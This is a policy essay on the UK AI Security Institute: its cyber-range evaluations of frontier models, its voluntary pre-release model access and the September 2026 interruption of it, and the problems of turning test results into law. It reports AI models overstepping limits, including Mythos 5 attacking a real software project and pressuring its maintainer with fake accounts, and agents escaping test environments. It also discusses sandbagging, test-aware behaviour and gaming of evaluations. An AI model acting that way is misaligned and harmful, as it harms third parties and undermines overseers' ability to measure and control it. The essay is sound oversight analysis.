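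AISI's harder tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building another range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and intended it to stay difficult for some time. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

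| Range | What the model faces | Full solutions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network with a deliberately planted way in; 32 steps | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 for a newer version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A better-defended company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

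Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra at about $168. Running a test is therefore cheap, but designing one takes specialists months, and the test may give a useful comparison only once. If models keep improving at their current rate, AISI will need more test designers to understand next year's models as well as it understands this year's, which would be difficult on a flat budget.

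The Zero Energy result gave the state an independent check on a company. OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the highest cybersecurity category of its own risk framework, and AISI's findings supported that rating. This is roughly what Sunak had in mind in 2023 when he objected to companies marking their own homework. The result also reached defenders through the National Cyber Security Centre, which warned organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

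### What the tests cannot show

No security team monitored Zero Energy or responded to the intruder, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. In The Last Ones, models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. These tests therefore cannot show whether the same models would get into a well-defended company's network and stay there unnoticed. AISI also set up Zero Energy incorrectly, giving the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. According to Thesis9, the models had no passwords but effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.

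AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it does not show what the public could get the released version to do. OpenAI tightened the safeguards before launch.

In other respects AISI's tests probably understate what models can do. For its estimates of doubling time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure. Results also depend on the tools and instructions a model is given. When AISI spent two weeks improving these for one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and a determined attacker could spend longer on such improvements.

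A success in one of these tests is therefore much more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a network can clearly do so under those conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed at Zero Energy because it needed more time or better instructions. So AISI would struggle to certify that a model is not dangerous, even though it can discover that one is.

Small samples add some uncertainty. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts about one time in twenty. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Only six tasks in the basic suite take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans have tried them. The general trend looks firmer. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if AISI leaves out any single model from before Mythos Preview, and results from the non-profit METR imply 4.2 months for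 software tasks.

Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tests, which is sensible when a published biology test might help someone misuse a model, and the *Trends Report* does not name the models in its results. But AISI is more open with some of its other work. It gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, which other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Its 2026 cyber publications also name the models and give the number of attempts, so other experts can criticise the work but not repeat it.

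Each result also applies to only one version of a model. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, which the version AISI had tested a few weeks earlier could not do. Testing shortly before release can also miss problems that arise while a developer is still training a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported that AISI addressed some of these limitations in technical guidance published in October 2026.

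The AI Security Institute (AISI) can use its test results to warn the government about what open-weight models, which anyone can download, will soon be able to do. It found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. When AISI finds a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, ministers may have about half a year before people can use something similar with the safeguards removed, and few bills get through Parliament that quickly.

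### How easily Britain could lose this expertise

AISI's leadership has changed often. Beaumont was its director when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), but he had been there only a few months. By the following November, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who addressed its letter to the prime minister. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024, provided some continuity, but in September 2026 she became vice-chair and took a second job as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

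Turnover among the testers probably matters more. A headcount of over a hundred does not show how many of the people hired in 2023 are still there, and the pay gap gives them a continuing reason to leave. A tester who leaves after two years of learning how to get the best performance out of a model takes much of that skill with them.

The 2025 name change affected AISI's areas of expertise. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that its partners now included the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, as well as the Home Office. Such partnerships make possible tests like Zero Energy, which was built with the cyber centre's advice.

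AISI continued to study AI's effects on society. The *Trends Report*, published ten months after the change, included research on political persuasion and on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. In one reassuring result, people who used a chatbot to look into political issues ended up about as well informed as those who searched the internet. Publishing findings like this makes AISI's warnings more credible.

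Ministers named bias and discrimination as subjects for evaluation in 2023, but the *Trends Report* does not include them in its list of testing areas. AISI could supply plenty of evidence for a law on cyberattacks or biological weapons, but much less for one on discrimination by AI models. If the government waits for AISI's evidence before legislating, the remit it sets for AISI partly determines which laws it will be ready to write.

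The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 seems to have done AISI little harm so far. AISI's staff finished Zero Energy and published the results within five months of the announcement, and the October package increased its funding. The £240 million was not guaranteed even before the reorganisation, because DSIT had described its figures as a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes it judged to be underperforming.

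AISI's success may be a more immediate danger, because ministers keep giving it new work. Narayan said in October that it would help shape international thinking on technical standards as part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, but they also warn against overstretching its technical staff. They do not want it to become a research funder, though it already has a grants programme worth more than £15 million.

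ARIA has no regulatory powers, but its Act bars ministers from dissolving it until 2032, ten years after the Act passed. Parliament could have given AISI the same statutory protection in 2023 without first deciding how to regulate frontier AI.

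## Access to models by agreement, and its interruption in September 2026

AISI depends on developers to share new models before release. Leading companies mostly did so until September 2026, when AISI did not receive at least one important model and American officials asked two companies to withhold others.

### How a model reaches the testers

The arrangement dates from the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where governments and leading developers agreed that states should help test new models. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who then chaired the Commons science committee, called it "an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the institute, as Wired-Gov reported. It was a political statement with no penalty attached, so publicity was about the only sanction available. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, Clark's committee reported in May 2024 that the institute had been unable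 to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

The government then signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both are statements of intent that no court would enforce. When an MP asked in October 2025 how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public, Narayan replied that AISI tested models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. "Engaged with" is vaguer than "tested", but AISI's coverage had probably improved since 2024.

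Under these agreements, the developer chooses which version of a model to share and when. Testers send the model instructions over a connection and run the tests on their own computers, so they do not need its weights. However, they need a version that the public will not get. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gives models access to the open internet during cyber tests and has some of their safety filters disabled. The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer can fix the problems before launch or launch anyway.

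No law sets a minimum period for testing, so the developer's launch date usually determines how long AISI has. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week OpenAI released it. A few days can be enough for automated tests, some of which a model finishes in hours, but not for slower work. If a developer allows only one week, AISI cannot spend a fortnight tuning the model, as it once did with a leading model, and the results will probably understate what the model can do.

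The law also does not cover what AISI may publish. AISI publishes findings under its own name, but it depends on the companies it writes about, so its willingness to embarrass them matters. On 23 October 2026, AISI (2026) published an unflattering account of Anthropic's Mythos 5. During a cyber test in July, the model had attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

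AISI published this account less than two weeks after ministers announced that its access to new models was secure again, so dependence on developers has not silenced it. But a finding that embarrassed only the developer would be better evidence of independence, because this attack came from AISI's own test and AISI had its own failure to explain.

### What each side gains

The state gets a warning before the public gets the model, and it has an easier time keeping its testers.

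Developers get expert testing from people who can consult the intelligence agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities that attackers might otherwise have found first. A company that cooperates can also tell customers and MPs that a government has examined its model, and can argue more strongly against a law that would compel it to cooperate.

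A developer that lends AISI a model gives up some secrecy and perhaps some time. Since July 2026 it has also had to consider that the test itself might go wrong. Mythos 5 misbehaved in a challenge that AISI ran 122 times, using several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI responded creditably, containing the incident within about an hour of discovering it and publishing a report a week later. Even so, companies that lend it models with their safeguards off will have noted the risk.

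All of this assumes that a developer is free to share its model with Britain, which may not be the case. In June 2026 the American government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both, as Kelly (2026) recalled in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Late that month it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions soon afterwards, but it had shown that it could decide which foreigners used an American model.

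### September 2026 in date order

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. It had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. AISI had not tested it. Jones reported that Anthropic had never before bypassed AISI when releasing a model. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that only a set of US organisations had access, and that it was coordinating with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad.

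On 7 September, while AISI was having trouble getting access to a company's model, the chair of the Commons business committee wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that MPs were having trouble meeting AISI. The committee had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for an answer, according to the letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026). AISI then proposed a date when Parliament was in recess.

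By 9 September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing while giving similar American organisations access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Its statement did not contradict the report, and de Zoete later acknowledged that AISI lacked access to the model.

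Three more models came out on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. The same day, the business committee published letters inviting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to give evidence. One of its proposed questions was whether the law should require testing before release (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

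On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg a day later (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partner countries received the models.

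The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had withdrawn the request. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its pre-release access to models, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. On 13 October de Zoete finally appeared before the business committee. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given evidence an hour earlier, and MPs had asked them how they worked with AISI, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

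### Anthropic's choice and Washington's request

The press accounts disagree about who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In early September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described the decision as Anthropic's own, as Kelly did. Two weeks later, Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House's request. Both accounts could be true if officials made the request before 1 September and Anthropic chose to honour it. If they made it later, Anthropic decided on the first refusal by itself.

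The American official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Perhaps American officials had already finished reviewing Astra, or perhaps the policy was less strict than the official suggested. Washington may also have been stricter about the Mythos models, since it had restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June.

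On balance, Anthropic's decision not to share Mythos 5.1 in September looks like a choice made under pressure from the US government. No published order prohibited sharing it, but the government had cut off Anthropic's foreign users only three months earlier, and Anthropic's announcement tied any wider access to coordination with the government.

It is also unclear how many models the interruption affected, though it was at least one and perhaps four. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the launch of Opus 5.5 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan named only Mythos 5.1 as withheld. All three models launched on 22 September were already out when Politico published its story, so AISI could by then use them as any customer could, with the safeguards on. It may have lost the chance to examine them before launch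 with the safeguards off.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted 41 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement. The longer figure is the better measure of what AISI lost, because its testers lacked access to the model from the day others began using it.

### Failure or recovery?

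One reading of these weeks is that voluntary access failed when it mattered. AISI exists to examine models like Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards and was built for cyberattacks and biology, two of AISI's main subjects. AISI had also found that freely downloadable models match the cyber abilities of closed ones after four to seven months. Its testers had lost between a fifth and a third of that warning time if they received Mythos 5.1 on the day of Narayan's announcement, and more if they received it later.

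In Anthropic's defence, only vetted American organisations could use the model, so few people could have misused it against Britain. Losing access would have been worse if the model had been on general sale. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, which the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity, so it still had some access to frontier models. The September interruption was therefore a partial failure, though AISI could do nothing about it by itself.

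The other reading is that British expertise and diplomacy restored access within weeks. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. A country without a serious testing body would have had little to ask for. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, so its findings are useful to American officials too.

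There is little evidence that British lobbying changed Washington's mind. British ministers had an obvious interest in claiming credit for the reversal, and neither President Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters when the story broke. American policy was also shifting for other reasons. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House had asked for a delay and had never announced a permanent ban. British testers might eventually have received some models without any lobbying, though perhaps not before release.

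Diplomacy probably helped, but nobody can say by how much. Expertise seems to have been necessary but clearly wasn't sufficient, because AISI had the same expertise on 1 September as on 12 October.

Events after October were more encouraging. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. According to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament on 3 December that AISI was on good terms with companies such as Anthropic and was still testing leading models before release. Elmore did not name the models or say how long AISI had with each, and his answer would be true even if a company had withheld one.

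When Bloomberg asked whether the October deal would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

This is a problem for the British approach, which relies partly on a credible threat of legislation to keep developers cooperating. Parliament can threaten Anthropic with a law but has no comparable leverage over the White House.

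Britain also cannot safely rely on American tests instead. The White House has not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), staff at the American testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. If British officials had to wait for American reviews, they might not know what the Americans had tested for or why a review was taking so long.

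### What a British law could have compelled

Proposals to give AISI a legal right to examine frontier models before release multiplied that autumn. If Parliament had already granted that right, its effect in September would have depended on how the law defined the companies it covered and on how far the US government was willing to go.

Parliament can pass a law that covers companies abroad, but enforcing it is harder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and described those firms as outside Britain's jurisdictional reach. That slightly overstates the problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London and sell to British customers, so a British regulator could fine their local subsidiaries or restrict their sales. But the models may be on servers in the United States, controlled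 by people whom British courts cannot easily reach.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, has already met this difficulty in enforcing the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other websites. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. 4chan, which had earlier sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. A large AI company with British staff and customers would have much more to lose, so it would be more likely to comply, at least while its own government didn't object.

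| Situation | What a British access law could add |
|---|---|
| The company is reluctant and Washington has no view | A great deal, because the company risks penalties in Britain and has no conflicting duty |
| Washington asks the company to wait but issues no order | A legal reason to turn the request down, unless Washington replaces it with an order |
| Washington forbids sharing under export law | Very little, because the company would have to break American law to comply |
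| The company does not offer the model in Britain | Nothing if the duty depends on selling the model in Britain; more if it covers every frontier developer that does business there |

The second and fourth situations occurred together in September 2026. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so a law requiring testing before sale in Britain would not have applied to it. The usual penalty, a ban on British sales, would have had no effect either. British banks and hospitals already lacked the model and might have wanted it for their own defence.

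A broader law, covering any frontier developer with a British business, would have applied, and would have been most useful against an informal request. Anthropic could have told the White House that it was legally obliged to share the model with AISI, which is much easier for a company to say than that it would prefer to share it. American officials would then have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order, which would have brought publicity and a diplomatic quarrel. They might well have issued one, since they had been willing to restrict exports in June.

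British law would have achieved almost nothing against a formal US order. Anthropic's leadership, most of its staff and probably its most valuable computers are in the United States, and no company in that position would defy American export law to satisfy a British regulator. Parliament could fine Anthropic for obeying the US government, but AISI would still not have the model.

Testers also get less from a legal right of access than from a willing company. An Act can require a developer to provide a model with its safeguards off, but it cannot easily make the developer's engineers explain the model's quirks or suggest where to look for problems. Testers who don't know a model well tend to underestimate what it can do, so even with a law, AISI would have reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

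The law would have had the most force over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. But its parent company is American, and the US government could ask it to wait, as it asked the others. For the other frontier developers, an Act could protect AISI if a company changed its mind about giving access, but only an agreement with the United States could protect it against another request like the one in September.

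## Turning test results into enforceable rules

AISI can report that a model broke into a simulated company network in twelve out of twelve attempts, but that finding doesn't legally require anyone to do anything. To create a legal duty, Parliament would have to decide which companies it covers, what event triggers it, which test applies, what score is too dangerous, what happens to a company that fails or refuses the test, and how the company can appeal. It would also need to know whether a second team running the test would get the same result.

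A duty to submit new models for testing before release can take a weaker or a stronger form. Under the weaker form, the company must hand the model over and wait, but may then release it whatever the testers find. The stronger form also requires the model to pass, so the company may not release one that the testers judge too dangerous.

It is easy to confuse mandatory testing with limits on the pace of AI development. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing and warned that a law to restrict the pace of development could leave Britain without technology it needs, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A duty to submit models for testing would slow development only by the length of the testing period, which might be a few weeks.

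Parliament could write most of the weaker duty without a single test result:

| Part | Wording that needs no test results | What AISI's evidence could add | What evidence cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any company that does business in Britain and spent more than a set sum on training a model | Whether cheaper models have similar abilities | How many harmless models to test in order to catch a dangerous one |
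| Trigger | 30 days before anyone outside the company uses the model | How much abilities change between versions, and how long good testing takes | How long customers should wait |
| Test | The company must give AISI a working model with its safeguards off | Methods and margins of error | Which harms matter enough to test for |
| Threshold | None, because the company only has to submit | How a score relates to harm outside the laboratory | How much risk is acceptable |
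| Consequence | A fine for failing to submit | Whether a company's fix has worked | Whether to give up a useful model to avoid a risk |
| Appeal | A right to take AISI's demand to a tribunal | Records that let a tribunal check the work | Who bears the risk until the tribunal decides |

### Coverage and trigger

In 2024 ministers suggested choosing which models to regulate partly by their scores on tests of dangerous abilities. That would work badly for a duty to submit models to AISI, because the only scores available before submission come from the company. The company would in effect decide whether the law covered its model. Parliament would do better to use a measure that leaves financial records, such as the cost of training or the computing power used.

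Any computing threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in an American executive order. The objection is reasonable, since the two thresholds differed by a factor of ten (10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and recommends that officials be able to change both the measure and the number. AISI could tell them when to do so, for instance if it found that models trained with less computation had become as capable as those above the threshold. A threshold set too low would also overstretch AISI, which does not have the staff to test every start-up's model.

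"Release" is an unclear legal trigger when a company launches a model for approved partners only, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Some harm also occurs before release. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents carrying out tasks set by humans took consequential actions their operators had not intended. The business committee noted that some agents had broken out of test environments. If Parliament wants to cover such events, it needs a trigger during development.

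The trigger matters most for open-weight models because a regulator can fine a developer after it publishes the weights but cannot get them back. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, proposed on 5 December that developers give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release.

### The test and the threshold

Parliament would have few foreign tests to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across sixteen jurisdictions. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those, in the EU and South Korea, required developers to evaluate their models. The most common arrangement was company self-assessment.

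The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act gives little further guidance, so developers have to work out what an evaluation is while researchers still disagree about it.

EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to apply this standard to tests that a regulator might demand. Several of its authors work for the EU's AI Office. In the paper, a test is suitable if it is realistic, tied to a specific risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to register differences between models. It is necessary if no equally informative test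 would burden the company less, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what the regulator learns. Sensitivity is already a problem for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, because the range cannot show which of two models is better if both win every time.

One proposal is to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the cheap ones fail to rule out a serious risk. In the proposal's example, a regulator worries that people will use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The regulator starts with HonestCyberEval, which gives the model the sections of code that contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success proves little, so the regulator can then move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or to CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to be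 the most expensive of the three.

AISI's own tests are usually more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. HonestCyberEval is different because it gives the model more help than a real attacker would have. A law could therefore exempt a company from the longer tests if its model fails an easy one, provided the testers made a proper effort.

A test result doesn't determine what score is good enough to pass. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) reports that no adopted standard, guideline or court decision explains what level is appropriate. The paper gives the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Developers can set the software to miss fewer cancers, but more healthy people will then get false alarms. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but someone has to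 decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended measuring the marginal risk of frontier AI, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. AISI did this when it compared amateurs using a model with amateurs using only the internet. Its scientists can measure how much a model increases the chance that someone will produce a feasible plan for a virology procedure, but they have no special authority to decide how large an increase is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the government must make such decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them. The first gap it listed in Britain's approach was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm.

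### Consequences and appeals

If companies must submit models for testing, refusing is a clear breach, and a regulator can fine the company without knowing anything about the model. Stopping a release is harder to justify. As a middle option, an Act could require the company to answer AISI's findings in writing or keep certain safeguards switched on.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, officials ask whether the same action would be justified under each of them. If AISI cannot tell whether a model would defeat a well-defended network, closer monitoring of the model's users is sensible either way, but a ban makes sense only if the model would succeed. The paper also recommends that officials rely on a result only as far as the evidence supports it. AISI tests models with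 their safeguards off, so an alarming result is a good reason to require safeguards but a weaker reason to ban the version that has them.

The legal consequence of a test result also affects whether companies stay in the British market. Reynolds's stated objection was that unilateral British rules could cut the country off from technology developed abroad. This is a stronger argument against requiring models to pass tests than against requiring developers to submit them for testing. A developer might skip Britain rather than risk a public refusal, but most leading developers already submit their models voluntarily.

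European courts hearing appeals allow regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments, because a judge would be no better placed to repeat them later. British judges are similarly reluctant to redo a specialist's work. An appeal would therefore mostly examine whether AISI had followed its own method and given the company a fair chance to respond. AISI would have to set that method before testing, as the same paper on validity recommends where feasible. A company's lawyers could have cited AISI's mistake in setting up Zero Energy in an appeal.

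AISI also keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret. A company cannot easily dispute a test it has not seen, but if AISI reveals the test, the company can train its next model on it. British courts already hold closed hearings with security-cleared lawyers in some national security cases, and could probably do so here. The delay caused by appeals is harder to fix. If a ban stays in force during a six-month appeal, the company may win only after competitors have overtaken its model. If the ban is suspended, the public has no protection in the months when the model is newest.

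### How much weight the tests could bear in court

Some of the uncertainty in test results is easy to remove by running more attempts. A law might forbid the release of any model that breaks into a certain network more than half the time. If testers made ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would stay within the limit about 37% of the time by luck, and a model with a true rate of 40% would exceed it about 17% of the time. With a hundred attempts, these error rates would fall to about 3% and 2%. A successful run on Zero Energy costs about $168, so a hundred attempts at that price would cost under $20,000.

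More attempts do not help if the testers have not found the tools and instructions that get the model to perform at its best. Even the wording of a message matters. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in AISI's research on sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. If a law fixed the wording, the tools and the number of days, a second team would probably get a similar result. But attackers would not have to keep to those limits, so making the test more repeatable could also make it less realistic.

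A legal pass mark would also give developers a reason to train their models to do badly on the known tests, which is easier than making them safe. At present a developer loses little if AISI finds that its model is dangerous, but under a pass mark, a high score for dangerous capabilities could block a launch.

One difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, and the frontier models did well above chance. Even the four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about four times in five.

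It is less clear whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

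*SayDo* (2026), a study of how safely models behave in chat and when controlling robots, found mixed evidence on whether models act differently when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it showed signs of suspecting a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. But the study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected a test and considered refusing a hazardous instruction, but followed it after guessing that the test "probably wants the pour done".

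Suppose that suspecting a test caused the whole drop in the unsafe rate from 39% to 24%. If the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 36% when the true rate was 39%. That error would matter only for a model close to the legal limit. If the model suspected a test in four-fifths of episodes, they would measure 27%, and a court should not rely on that number. Testers cannot easily tell how often a model suspects a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

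This problem mainly affects tests of how a model tends to behave. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test. So results on dangerous abilities could support a legal decision sooner than results on whether a model is honest or obeys its operators, although a model might also hide an ability on purpose. Metreweli compared AI testing with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Regulators in those fields have an easier job in this respect, since a drug does not act differently because it is in a trial.

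Finally, tests become outdated. Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every five months. At that pace, models would reach a threshold set at eight times the ability of today's best model in fifteen months. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had been in Parliament for more than twelve months by late November 2026. A threshold that marks real danger works as intended when models reach it. But if it was only meant to pick out the few most advanced models, officials will have to keep raising it, which is a good reason to leave the number out of the Act.

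### Should rules wait for better evidence?

The dispute over evidence-based AI policy began largely in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That month Bommasani and colleagues argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because a significant law might otherwise do more harm than good. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz went further and wanted no departure from existing regulation until people understood AI's marginal risks. In January 2026 the British government's spokesperson made a milder argument in the Lords, warning that without a shared scientific understanding the country could underreact to threats or overcorrect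 against innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence delays action and favours industry, because the evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. And there is no data on unprecedented harms until they happen, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

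One practical argument for a legal duty to document risks is that it would weaken companies' incentive to leave them unrecorded. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opposing lawyer could later show to a jury. Because people in those companies are best placed to record the evidence, a government that waits for it to accumulate may wait a long time.

They also compare today's calls for more research with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and note that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The comparison also relies on two cases in which the early warnings proved correct. A fair test would include technologies that people feared but that proved harmless, and nobody in this dispute seems to have listed any.

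The charge of denial and delay is only partly true of Britain. The government funded AISI to look for risks and publish alarming results, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to hide them. But ministers never specified how much evidence would be enough to act on. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed a remedy, a blueprint that sets out in advance which responses should follow which findings. People who disagree about what AI will do can still agree on how to respond if it does those things. If Britain had adopted such a blueprint in 2024, AISI's cyber results would by now have triggered an agreed response. Instead, ministers add each result to the evidence base and decide case by case what to do.

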